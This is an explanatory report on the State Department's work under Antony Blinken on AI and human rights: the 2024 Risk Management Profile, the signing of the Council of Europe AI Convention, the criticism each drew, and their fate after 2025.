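# Antony Blinken's State Department and AI human rights commitments

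## How Blinken's State Department came to treat AI as a human rights question

Antony Blinken was US Secretary of State under President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025. During his tenure, the department made three commitments on artificial intelligence and human rights. In 2023 the United States chaired the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments founded in 2011 that coordinates policy on human rights online. Part of the coalition's work concerned AI. On 25 July 2024 the department published the *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* (the Profile), a voluntary guide for governments, companies and civil society groups that build or use AI. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Convention). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation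 of 46 European states, separate from the European Union.

All three start from the idea that an AI system should be judged by its effect on recognised human rights. This was not an obvious approach for a foreign ministry. Seven months before Blinken took office, Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren’t Yet Serious About AI’s Risk to Human Rights* (2020) reported the finding that most governments paid lip service to human rights in their national AI strategies.

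### What the framing covers, and what it leaves out

AI most often affects the rights to privacy, equal treatment, free expression and a remedy when a government violates any of these. These rights come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the treaties that followed it. In *Remarks of OSTP Director Arati Prabhakar at the Summit for Democracy* (2023), Prabhakar, then President Biden's science adviser, said that existing AI systems had already done harm, and her first example was the wrongful arrest of Black men. Such an arrest violates the man's right to liberty and probably his right to equal treatment, and it gives him a complaint against a specific police force.

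An official worried about catastrophe would notice little of that. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden's main order on AI, defines "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose systems that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A face-matching program that misidentifies suspects does none of these things, so by that test it is harmless. An official thinking about military rivalry or exports may even see it as an asset, if an American company makes it and friendly governments buy it.

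The rights-based framing is weaker for catastrophic risks. A model that could help someone design a pathogen threatens the right to life, so human rights law covers it in principle. But that law developed mostly around identifiable victims and the conduct of states, and it gives engineers little help in deciding which dangerous capabilities to test for or what result should stop a release. The Biden administration never chose one framing over the other. Executive Order 14110 has long passages on weapons as well as on discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, told a London audience that "we must manage all these dangers to make sure that AI is truly safe."

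For diplomats, international human rights law had a fairly plain advantage over American civil rights law and the many available AI ethics principles. Civil rights law stops at the border, and ethics principles have only as much authority as their signatories give them. Nearly every state has already accepted some human rights obligations, so an American ambassador who objects to a surveillance system does not first have to persuade the other government to adopt a new standard. The White House relied on this reasoning in an October 2024 summary of its AI work, which presented the Convention as affirming that existing human rights obligations apply to AI. The Geneva Academy's *Human Rights and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had made a similar case for putting international human rights law at the centre of AI governance.

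The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, disagreed with the emphasis on harm. While the department was preparing its guidance, the center argued that the larger threat to human rights often lies in failing to use AI where it could help. This argument has some merit, since a government that refuses a useful diagnostic tool also affects people's right to health. But the center was disputing how to weigh human rights, and it accepted that they should be weighed.

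Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build most AI systems. The usual way to address this gap is through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect human rights, companies should respect them, and victims need a remedy. The principles are not themselves law, although some legislatures have since written parts of them into statute.

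In practice, companies are expected to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and answering for the harm they may do to human rights. The National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025) sets out the steps: assess actual and potential effects, act on the findings, track whether the action worked, and tell people what was done. For example, before selling face-matching software to a police force, a company would ask whom the errors are likely to hurt and how that force treats dissidents. It might then change the product or refuse the customer. Later it would check whether the change had helped and publish an account of what it did.

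### Blinken's two arguments

Blinken made two arguments about AI and human rights, often within a few sentences of each other, and they lead to different policies. The first is that AI can violate people's rights no matter who operates it. If so, every government, including the American one, needs rules for its own use of AI. The second is that authoritarian states use AI for repression, so democracies have to stay ahead in the technology and write the rules for it. If that is right, American technological leadership is itself a way of protecting human rights.

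Rivalry was part of the argument from the start. In July 2021 Blinken spoke at a summit of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. Peterson (2021), in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*, reported Blinken's view that it was not enough to "highlight the horrors of techno-authoritarianism" and that democracies had to offer their own model of governance. Sullivan (2021), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*, linked human rights and rivalry more closely, listing mass surveillance and automated disinformation alongside rivals' dominance of supply chains as parts of the same worsening situation.

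A year later, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, interviewed Blinken at the 2022 RightsCon, an annual conference on human rights and technology. *Secretary Antony J. Blinken With Maria Ressa on Digital Diplomacy* is mostly about disinformation and what Blinken called digital authoritarianism. His main example was China's mass surveillance of the Uyghurs and other minorities. His remedies were export controls on surveillance equipment, tools for getting around censorship, money for independent media, and American influence in the bodies that set technical standards. To the extent that technology carries values, he wanted them to be "liberal values, not illiberal ones." AI itself hardly came up. The department had a human rights policy on technology before the surge of interest in chatbots, and later extended it to cover AI.

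The fullest list of dangers appeared on 24 July 2023 in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, a Financial Times article by Blinken and the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo. They named false information, bias and discrimination, repressive or destabilising misuse, and the spread of knowledge for making a bioweapon or conducting a cyberattack. They also promised to work with other governments on "longer-term AI risks", without describing them. Blinken's concerns about AI therefore went beyond harms to rights. The article does not mention China, but China Daily (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, took it as proof that Washington already saw AI as a battleground.

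In 2024 Blinken made both arguments a standard part of his speeches. VOA's *Promoting the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes his remarks at the Summit for Democracy in Seoul that March, where he described governments using "AI tools, like facial recognition and bots, to surveil their own citizens" and to harass journalists and human rights defenders. He wanted a technological future that was "inclusive, rights-respecting", and he thought democracies could best achieve it by leading the world in AI innovation.

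Blinken (2024) gave the longest account of the policy in *2024 RSA Conference Address*, delivered to a cybersecurity conference in San Francisco in May. He set out five lines of technology diplomacy: directing technology towards human welfare, shaping the rules for it, competing commercially, securing supply chains, and restricting exports to rivals. The AI risks he named included lost jobs, false information, bias, discrimination and autonomous weapons. On the same day he released the department's new cyberspace and digital strategy. CSIS's *A New Future for Digital Solidarity*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, called the strategy's approach "human rights-centric", a label that fits the speech only loosely.

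In December 2024, a month before he left office, Blinken chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The record of the Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) shows him adapting the case to a body that deals with war and peace. He spoke of cyberattacks that are harder to trace and of weapons that malfunction and start a conflict by accident. He also presented a violation of rights as a security threat, describing AI-enabled surveillance of journalists and dissidents as "destabilizing societies". In the same speech he made the first argument more directly than he usually did. He told the Council that the countries that had signed the Convention had promised that their own conduct would safeguard people's rights, democratic government and the rule of law "when we use AI."

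That "we" is unusual. Blinken's examples of governments abusing AI in these speeches were foreign: China, "strategic rivals", "repressive regimes". He listed bias and discrimination, the harms most familiar in the United States, without citing a case. Other parts of the administration were more direct. Prabhakar's example was one, and the White House acknowledged in a March 2023 fact sheet that misuse of technology occurs "in both autocracies and democracies alike". Part of the difference comes from the job, since a Secretary of State talks about other countries. Even so, the lack of examples from democracies left his case for rules on their own use of AI weaker than his case against authoritarian use.

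### The offices and their mandate

Blinken came to the post believing the department knew too little about technology. Peterson reported his recollection that, in the Obama administration, he had needed scientists in the room just to tell him whether he needed scientists in the room. In 2022 he opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy under Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer and software executive who also oversaw a smaller office for critical and emerging technology. Fick told senators at a November 2023 hearing, printed as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), that his teams handled AI diplomacy with other governments, while a separate chief AI officer, Matthew Graviss, ran the department's own use of the technology.

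The department's human rights expertise was mainly in the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, which reported to Uzra Zeya, the Under Secretary for Civilian Security, Democracy, and Human Rights. The bureau prepares the department's annual reports on human rights in other countries, and it had funded internet freedom projects long before AI became a subject for diplomats. Fick's bureau therefore approached AI as a matter of technology and competition, while the bureau under Zeya approached it through human rights abuses.

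Fick's testimony is the clearest account of how the department fitted the two together. Senator Ben Cardin, the committee's chairman, asked what use voluntary standards were against countries that would ignore them. Fick agreed that adversaries would not comply, but said that a broad coalition behind a norm would put violators visibly outside it and give the United States "the legitimacy and the moral authority to call them out". He also said that the country was in a race and should not "hamstring" its advantage in innovation by limiting American companies, which was one reason for starting with voluntary commitments.

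At the same hearing, Fick also criticised the European Union's draft AI Act, partly because it would hinder cooperation between European and American law enforcement in areas such as facial recognition at borders. Four months later, in Seoul, Blinken named facial recognition as a tool of repression. These positions are in tension but compatible, since checking a passport is different from tracking a dissident. But the difference depends on who may use the system, what safeguards apply and what remedy exists for mistakes, and a rule that settles those questions has to apply to democracies too.

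The department's formal mandate came from section 11 of Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden told the Secretary of State to lead work with allies on AI outside military and intelligence matters, and to help build "a strong international framework" for managing its risks. That included persuading other countries to support voluntary commitments like those the American companies had made. Biden also gave the department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) a year to produce two documents meant to promote "safe, responsible, and rights-affirming development and deployment of AI abroad".

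"Rights-affirming" is a strong phrase for two fairly modest tasks. The first was an *AI in Global Development Playbook*, which was to apply the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to conditions in other countries. Human rights were one of the six kinds of condition listed. The second was a research agenda, with particular attention to AI's effects on labour markets. Section 11 contains no instruction to write the Profile or sign the Convention. The nearest basis for either is the general instruction to build an international framework, which left Blinken's department considerable choice about how far to pursue human rights.

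The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI was an early product of this diplomacy. The United States sponsored it, and all 193 members adopted it by consensus in March 2024. The resolution supports "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that respects human rights, according to ABC News' *Blinken announces aid for Sudan and talks about AI risks*. China was among the more than 100 co-sponsors. Such General Assembly resolutions are not binding, which helps explain the consensus.

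Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in October 2024, required the government to respect human rights in its own national security uses of AI. It also made Blinken's second argument policy, warning that losing the American lead would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide."

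## The 2024 Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights

The U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is a guide of about twenty pages for any organisation that designs, builds, buys or uses AI. Fick's cyberspace bureau published it after working with NIST and USAID. Its stated purpose is to give "non-exhaustive, non-binding guidance", and it carries no penalties or certification.

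People who build AI often know little about human rights, and specialists in human rights due diligence had produced little guidance specific to AI. To close this gap, the department built on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which many organisations already used, and added human rights questions at each step.

The Risk Management Profile gave three reasons for choosing human rights as the standard. Human rights apply in every country and already give governments a common language, as the UN resolution of March 2024 had confirmed. They concern companies as well as states, because of the UN Guiding Principles. And many of the risks of AI are themselves human rights risks. As examples, the department chose five rights that had come up in its consultations and matter in most sectors: privacy, equal protection, free expression, peaceful assembly and association.

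These are good reasons for agreeing on a vocabulary, but they are less help in answering an engineer's questions. A right to equal protection, for example, does not specify how much a system's error rates may differ between two groups. The department also quoted the UN resolution's call to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but did not name any.

### What the Profile adds to the NIST framework

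NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, wrote the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) on instructions from Congress. By NIST's count, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and habits. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it could hurt and whether to go ahead with it. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers ranking the risks, acting on them and responding when something goes wrong.

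Each function has numbered categories and subcategories, so Govern 1.4 is the fourth subcategory in the first category of Govern. A "profile" adapts the framework to a particular use or problem. NIST released a profile on generative AI the day after the State Department released its own.

The U.S. Department of State advised organisations to make human rights due diligence part of their ordinary risk management, alongside privacy and algorithmic impact assessments (Govern 1.4). It also recommended a public policy on AI and human rights (Govern 4.1), checks on data and systems from outside suppliers (Govern 6.1), and a procedure for withdrawing a system when feedback shows unacceptable effects on people's rights (Govern 1.7). A note also covers the rights of the workers who prepare training data.

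The Profile's advice is most detailed under Map. It recommends that organisations consult a varied internal team, end users and the communities a system could affect, before design starts and regularly afterwards (Map 1.2). It also recommends giving the system a specific and limited purpose (Map 1.1 and 3.3), weighing its benefits against its costs (Map 3.1 and 3.2), and comparing it with less risky alternatives. Developers can also write rights into the technical requirements (Map 1.6). One of the department's sample requirements is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users".

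Under Measure, an organisation should choose indicators of harm to rights (Measure 1.1) and use them regularly to assess matters such as safety, privacy and bias. The assessments should involve the people affected, along with internal experts who did not build the system, independent assessors or both (Measure 1.3). If a harm is hard to quantify, the organisation can assess it qualitatively (Measure 3.2). Under Manage, the organisation should include important human rights risks among its high priorities (Manage 1.3), make incidents public (Manage 4.3) and set up an office where people can seek redress (Manage 4.1).

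Little of this was new to human rights specialists, because the department drew much of it from the UN Guiding Principles and from UNESCO and OECD guidance. The profile is useful mainly for its cross-references, which let a compliance officer who already works through Govern 1.4 see exactly where a human rights assessment belongs. But most recommendations are only a few sentences long, and none sets a numerical threshold.

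The recommendations follow a table of things that go wrong. It takes the stages of a system's life from the NIST framework and pairs lapses at each stage with harms that may result. In shortened form:

| Stage | Example of a lapse | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Designers ignore foreseeable uses beyond the intended one | People use a vehicle-monitoring system to harass someone |
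| Collect and process data | Developers use data that under-represents some groups or languages | Higher error rates for those groups, leading to wrongful arrests or refused benefits |
| Build, verify and validate | Testing misses inaccurate or invented output, or staff act on output without checking it | Officials deny services on the basis of faulty results |
| Deploy and use | An organisation releases a model without safeguards or guidance on acceptable use | Users create fake intimate images or intimidate journalists into silence |
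| Operate and monitor | Nobody provides a way to report errors | The same unjust decision recurs and victims find no remedy |

The arrangement helps because harm often begins long before anyone notices it. When police use an AI system and wrongfully arrest someone, the cause may be a collection of photographs that a developer assembled years earlier.

### A translation tool for asylum claims

One of the harms in the table is an AI model failing when someone relies on it to translate asylum documents. The department mentioned this case only in passing, but it is a good test of the four functions.

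Suppose an immigration agency uses software to translate asylum applicants' written statements into English. The developers had little training text in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and the software gets a date wrong in one woman's statement. The translation contradicts what she said at her interview. The officer concludes that she lied and refuses her claim, and the agency sends her back to the government she fled.

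Under Govern, the agency would have published its policy on AI and human rights and set up a due diligence process before buying anything. It would have asked the vendor about the training data. It would also have decided in advance what evidence would make it withdraw the software, a decision that is much harder once staff depend on the software to get through a backlog.

Under Map, the agency would consult interpreters, asylum lawyers and former applicants. It would then write down a narrow purpose. Translating a statement for an officer to read is a separate purpose from judging whether the applicant is truthful, and the two carry different risks. The agency should then "demonstrate" that the software is on balance better suited to the task than options that pose fewer risks to human rights, and it should consider options without AI.

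The obvious alternative here is a human translator. If one is available within a week, unchecked machine translation probably fails the test, because it risks a person's life to save some money. If very few people can translate the language and applicants wait two years in detention, the comparison is closer, since the delay is also a serious harm. The department also wanted organisations to record what would make the AI system the better choice. In this case, that might be a rule requiring a human translator to check every passage an officer relies on to refuse a claim.

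This comparison is the most demanding part of the Profile. The department took the closely related test of net benefit from the White House budget office's rules, which were binding on federal agencies, but in the Profile it is only advice. The organisation that wants the software makes the comparison itself. It can use a qualitative argument where numbers are hard to get, and no outside body reviews its conclusion.

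Under the Measure function, the agency would test whether its judgement was right. It needs error rates for each language, because an average accuracy score across forty languages would hide the trouble with Tigrinya. It also needs a separate count of the mistakes that could change a decision, such as wrong names and dates. People who did not build the software should help check it.

Under Manage, the agency should rank errors by severity as well as likelihood, which puts a rare mistake that leads to deportation near the top. It should make incidents public, inform the communities affected, and offer redress. The wording on redress is careless, because Manage 4.1 provides for a point of contact for "users" whose rights an AI system has harmed, and the user of this software is the officer. The applicant has to rely on the next sentence, which advises states to give individuals access to courts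 and other remedies. The profile offers less support for redress to people harmed by a private company's system they never used.

The woman would also need to know that software had translated her statement. A complaints office is of little use to an applicant who blames her interpreter for the errors, or who is already being deported. In its table, the department warns that people often cannot tell when or how AI has harmed them, but the Profile does not recommend notifying each person individually.

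### Criticism and use

Before the Profile came out, the Center for Data Innovation objected that refusing to use AI can also harm human rights. In *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights*, Daniel Castro gave the examples of satellite images that reveal forced labour, cheap personalised teaching, and automated decisions with less bias than human ones. He wanted the department to prioritise such uses, and he thought that keeping AI from repressive governments would be "a fool's errand" as the technology spread.

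The published text partly reflects Castro's position. The department told organisations to maximise benefits as well as limit harms, and it mentioned identifying signs of forced labour, one of his own examples. The comparison with alternatives can also favour AI, as the case of the two-year wait shows. But the table contains only harms, and an agency that keeps a slow and biased human process has no corresponding duty to justify doing so. Castro was right that under this kind of guidance, a decision to use AI would face more scrutiny than a decision to do without it. That extra scrutiny seems justified for asylum claims, because a new system can repeat one mistake across thousands of files before anyone notices, but it is less obviously justified for a tool that looks for forced labour.

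Jeffrey Wells (2024), a cybersecurity specialist at George Mason University's National Security Institute, thought the department had asked for too little. In *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile*, he wrote that the profile reads as if the United States "does not wish to be the AI and human rights leader". He argued that the guidelines were "mere rhetoric" without enforcement. He wanted monitoring, incentives or penalties for companies, and more detail on bias.

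He was right about enforcement, but a foreign ministry cannot fine a software company for building a discriminatory product. Such penalties would have needed legislation. His complaint about bias is only partly fair. He called for diverse development teams and for systems that outsiders can audit, but the department had already recommended consulting diverse internal teams, training staff to detect bias and involving independent assessors. However, the Profile has no procedure for measuring bias and sets no level of bias at which an organisation should stop.

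In September 2024 two Democratic senators, Peter Welch and Richard Durbin, wrote to Blinken about the Profile (*Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI*, 2024). They praised it as "a critical first step" and urged the department to apply it, and expand it if necessary, to evaluate possible human rights violations in armed conflict. They had Israel's war with Hamas in mind, and pointed out that Israel had not endorsed the American-led declaration on military AI. They asked for answers to a list of questions by 21 October.

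The Profile had almost nothing for them to apply. Its only reference to war is a bracketed example, under Map, of a setting that can create different risks. Its five illustrative rights do not include the right to life. Some of the method would also make little sense on a battlefield, since an army cannot realistically consult the people it may bomb about the design of its targeting software. The laws of war have their own tests for such cases, including whether an attacker distinguishes civilians from fighters, and an expanded Profile would have had to incorporate them. The department did not expand the Profile before Blinken left. On 13 January 2025, the text on its website still had the same single reference to war.

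There is little evidence that anyone used the Profile. In January 2025 NIST directed readers to it from the framework's web page. The U.S. Responsible AI Procurement Index's *DOS Results*, part of an outside review of how federal departments buy AI, lists it as a source on the State Department. The senators also cited it. None of these references shows that an organisation changed or abandoned a system because of the Profile. Since the department did not ask users to report back, a company could have followed every recommendation without any public record of it.

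The department had to follow stricter rules for its own AI systems. Its September 2024 compliance plan described how it would meet the budget office's requirements, including how it would identify AI that affects people's rights or safety and shut down systems that did not comply (U.S. Department of State, 2024).

### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In its replacement, Executive Order 14179, he told three advisers to review all policies and other actions "taken pursuant to" the old order. This raised the question of whether the Profile was one of those actions.

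Castro had written that Biden's order directed the department to develop guidance on human rights risks. But section 11(c) of the White House's text calls for the development playbook instead, and the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) confirms that the department and USAID published that separately. The administration blurred the distinction by listing the Profile among the completed actions in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), a White House fact sheet on work done under the order. The fact sheet also lists the UN resolution, which section 11 did not specifically require either.

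Trump's advisers could reasonably have counted the Profile as an action under the order, since its nearest basis was the order's general instruction on an international framework. But revoking the order did not automatically cancel the Profile, and there was little need to repeal it because it is non-binding.

By September 2025, under the new administration, the U.S. Department of State had moved the Profile to an archive site with a banner saying the content is no longer updated. The banner covers everything the department released online under Biden, so it isn't evidence of a decision about the Profile in particular. A change at NIST is stronger evidence of one. By June 2026 NIST's page on the framework no longer mentioned the Profile, although it still promoted the generative AI profile from the same week of July 2024.

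In April 2025 Marco Rubio, Trump's Secretary of State, announced a "comprehensive reorganization plan" for the State Department. Castro (2025), in *Unlocking the Promise of AI for the State Department*, noted that most of the attention went to which bureaus and offices Rubio might cut. Castro was more interested in a plan to build AI into the department's diplomatic work, which was part of a draft executive order then in circulation that Rubio dismissed as a hoax.

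In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House then instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, on which the Profile is based. Mathias Risse, writing for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, took the plan as a sign that the administration did not regard AI as a human rights concern at all. The instruction to NIST is narrower, since it does not list human rights among the subjects to remove. The 2023 text, which NIST still had online in August 2026, describes the framework as "rights-preserving".

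The revision could still damage the Profile. The Profile lists AI-enabled disinformation in its table of harms and, in its notes, quotes NIST's advice to draw on "a diverse internal team". Its recommendations also depend on the numbering of the 2023 edition.

NIST has been slow to finish revising the framework. In August 2026 it described the revised version as "in progress", and none had appeared by November. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the administration's new name for the technology, but on 30 September 2026 it still listed the framework under its original title. In April NIST had also proposed a new profile for operators of critical infrastructure. The Profile's cross-references still work for now. If NIST renumbers the subcategories, a reader who looks up Govern 1.4 or Manage 4.1 may find something else there, and the State Department is no longer maintaining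 the Profile.

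## The US signature of the Council of Europe's AI convention

Unlike the Profile, which was voluntary guidance, the Convention is a treaty, so a state that ratifies it takes on legal duties once it enters into force. Richard Verma, one of Blinken's two deputies, signed it for the United States in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature that day at a conference of justice ministers. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the European Union also signed.

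The United States could sign because it had helped to write the text. The Council of Europe often opens its treaties to countries outside Europe, and the United States had already joined its 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. For the AI treaty, the Council's 46 member states negotiated with the EU and 11 non-members: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Drafting ran from 2022 to March 2024, and the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty that May.

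The non-members had no vote, but Hoxtell (2025) reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. His study, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, is based largely on seven anonymous interviews, mostly with people who took part. The American motives he reports match Blinken's two arguments. Officials wanted democracies to agree on what they should and should not do with AI, and they thought such an agreement would help in the rivalry with China. When Verma signed, the US State Department (2024) praised the treaty for defining "a shared baseline for rights-respecting AI activities by governments". The department did not mention companies, which American negotiators had tried to keep out of the treaty.

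### What the Convention requires

The treaty places its duties on states, mostly by requiring them to "adopt or maintain" measures to achieve some aim. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) explained that "maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has, and that guidance without legal force can also count as a measure. The drafters did not intend to create any new human rights. The report is the best guide to what the negotiators meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

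Articles 6 to 13 set out the convention's principles, which cover human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The text adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) is much firmer on some principles than on others. A state must take measures "to ensure" accountability for harm, but it need only take measures "as appropriate" on reliability, and it "is called upon" to set up supervised testing environments to support safe innovation. Article 6 lets each state apply all the principles in a way that suits its own legal system.

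The articles on remedies are more concrete. Article 14 requires states to ensure that organisations document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. The people affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and must be able to complain to a competent authority. This partly helps the asylum seeker in the translation example, who under the Profile might never have learned that software had translated her statement. But the state has to tell her only "where appropriate and applicable", and it decides which effects are significant. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which could include human review of a decision. States should also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, such as a chatbot on a government website.

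Much of Article 16, which covers risk management, resembles the Profile. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, these must include consulting the people whose rights are at stake and testing a system before its first use.

The article also requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not name any such uses. A government could decide that live facial recognition in public squares is compatible with human rights and keep using it.

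Compliance depends mostly on the states themselves. Each party must have an independent body to oversee its compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but the treaty creates no court or penalties.

### One screening tool, two users

Article 3 directly covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

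Suppose a company sells the same screening tool to a benefits agency and a supermarket chain. The agency uses it to pick out claims to investigate for fraud, and the supermarket uses it to choose which job applicants to interview. The tool marks people down for gaps in their work history, so it is often wrong about women who took time off to raise children.

If the country is a party, the treaty fully covers the agency's use of the tool. The state must have measures to guard against discrimination and assess the risk. A woman whose payments stop because of the tool must be able to find out enough to challenge the decision and have somewhere to complain. The agency cannot avoid these requirements by paying a contractor to run the software, because the contractor would be acting on its behalf.

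For the supermarket, the answer depends on the country's declaration. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. A rejected applicant there should get much the same protection as the benefits claimant. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Such a state must still do something about biased hiring software, but "administrative and voluntary measures" can be enough, according to the explanatory report. The state might rely on its existing discrimination law and a voluntary code for employers. The applicant would then have a right not to suffer discrimination, but might have no way of learning that software had rejected her.

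In the United States, even the benefits agency might fall outside the direct obligations, because state governments run many benefits, including unemployment insurance. Article 33 lets a federal country reserve the right to take on obligations consistent with its division of powers, as long as the central government remains bound. For matters under the states' jurisdiction, the federal government might then only have to inform the states of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act.

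### Security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, but that condition mostly restates duties the state already has. The treaty does not define national security. Its explanatory report says the treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security interests are at stake, and also covers any uses of a dual-use system that don't protect those interests. The treaty therefore covers a police force that uses face matching to find a burglar, but may not cover an intelligence service that uses the same software to find a foreign spy.

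The Convention excludes national defence completely, in words taken from the Council of Europe's founding statute. It therefore could not have resolved the questions Senators Welch and Durbin had asked Blinken about AI in war. It also excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention would probably cover a trial of an unfinished surveillance system on a real crowd, but it would not normally cover a laboratory experiment on stored data.

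Hoxtell's interviews suggest that American officials wanted the convention to cover national security rather than exempt it. They thought this would make it hard for governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, to join, and that democracies should not excuse themselves on security grounds. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had not given the Commission a mandate to negotiate on it. The Americans eventually accepted the exemption. This account depends on anonymous recollections from 2025, but one of the people Hoxtell cites for it came from a civil society group, which had little reason to flatter Washington.

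Civil society groups had opposed the exemption. In September 2023 they asked negotiators either to leave national security out of the text or to treat it only as a ground for restricting rights, when lawful, necessary and proportionate. *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page kept by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), records the request. The explanatory report contains very similar conditions, taken from existing human rights treaties. But a state can exempt its security agencies from the Convention's own system of risk assessment, remedies and oversight.

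### What the United States sought

From the beginning, the United States was willing to accept binding rules for governments and their contractors, but not for the rest of the private sector. In June 2023 it proposed that the treaty cover AI used "by or on behalf of" a party, and that any party could declare how much further it wanted to go. Bertuzzi (2023) quoted the proposal in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, an article for the news site Euractiv. He pointed out that treaties normally work the other way round, with governments having to opt out. An opt-in would spare a government the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

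Biden's negotiators also did not want to promise what he had no power to deliver. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and he could do little about private companies by executive order.

The dispute lasted almost until the end of the negotiations. Every provision was still provisional in a draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December. In January 2024 the talks stalled over whether the treaty should cover private companies, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

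Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach won. This is true of the detailed obligations, which apply to ordinary companies only if a state chooses to apply them. But the European Commission secured a requirement in the final text that governments address the risks companies create and declare how they will do so. Under the 2023 proposal, a government that said nothing about companies would have had no obligations concerning them.

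The United States also wanted to exclude civil society groups from the sessions where governments drafted the text. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that Washington had asked for closed drafting sessions and got them, and Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* repeated the report. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials protested that month. Outside groups could still attend the larger plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but they had little time to comment and could not share the drafting group's papers with their own members.

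Hoxtell reports that the United Kingdom and some EU countries also pushed for confidentiality, and that the Commission dropped its initial preference for openness. Officials said leaks were making the talks harder, which is plausible, since governments bargain less freely when their positions appear in the press. Still, the confidentiality is hard to reconcile with the Profile, in which the State Department advised organisations to consult affected communities before design starts.

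### Whether the looser text was worth it

Critics thought the negotiators had given up too much. A civil society letter published by the free expression group ARTICLE 19 asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemptions for security or defence (ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* lists the signatories). The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors" (quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*). This gap is large because companies build most AI systems and use many of them to make decisions about people.

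The companies' behaviour supports the critics. Their representatives realised early that the treaty would create few problems for them, and Hoxtell found that their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after a working draft came out in July 2023. The text also became weaker in less obvious ways. Bertuzzi had reported that some governments wanted to turn rights such as data protection and non-discrimination into more general "principles", and the final treaty lists both under that heading.

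Supporters reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* reported that the drafters had aimed for the broadest possible acceptance. Germany, France and several other EU countries preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few would join. They could accept a less ambitious text because the EU's own AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway. In the legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova similarly attributes the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated. Supporters also point to the Budapest Convention, which began with a mostly European membership and now has more than seventy parties.

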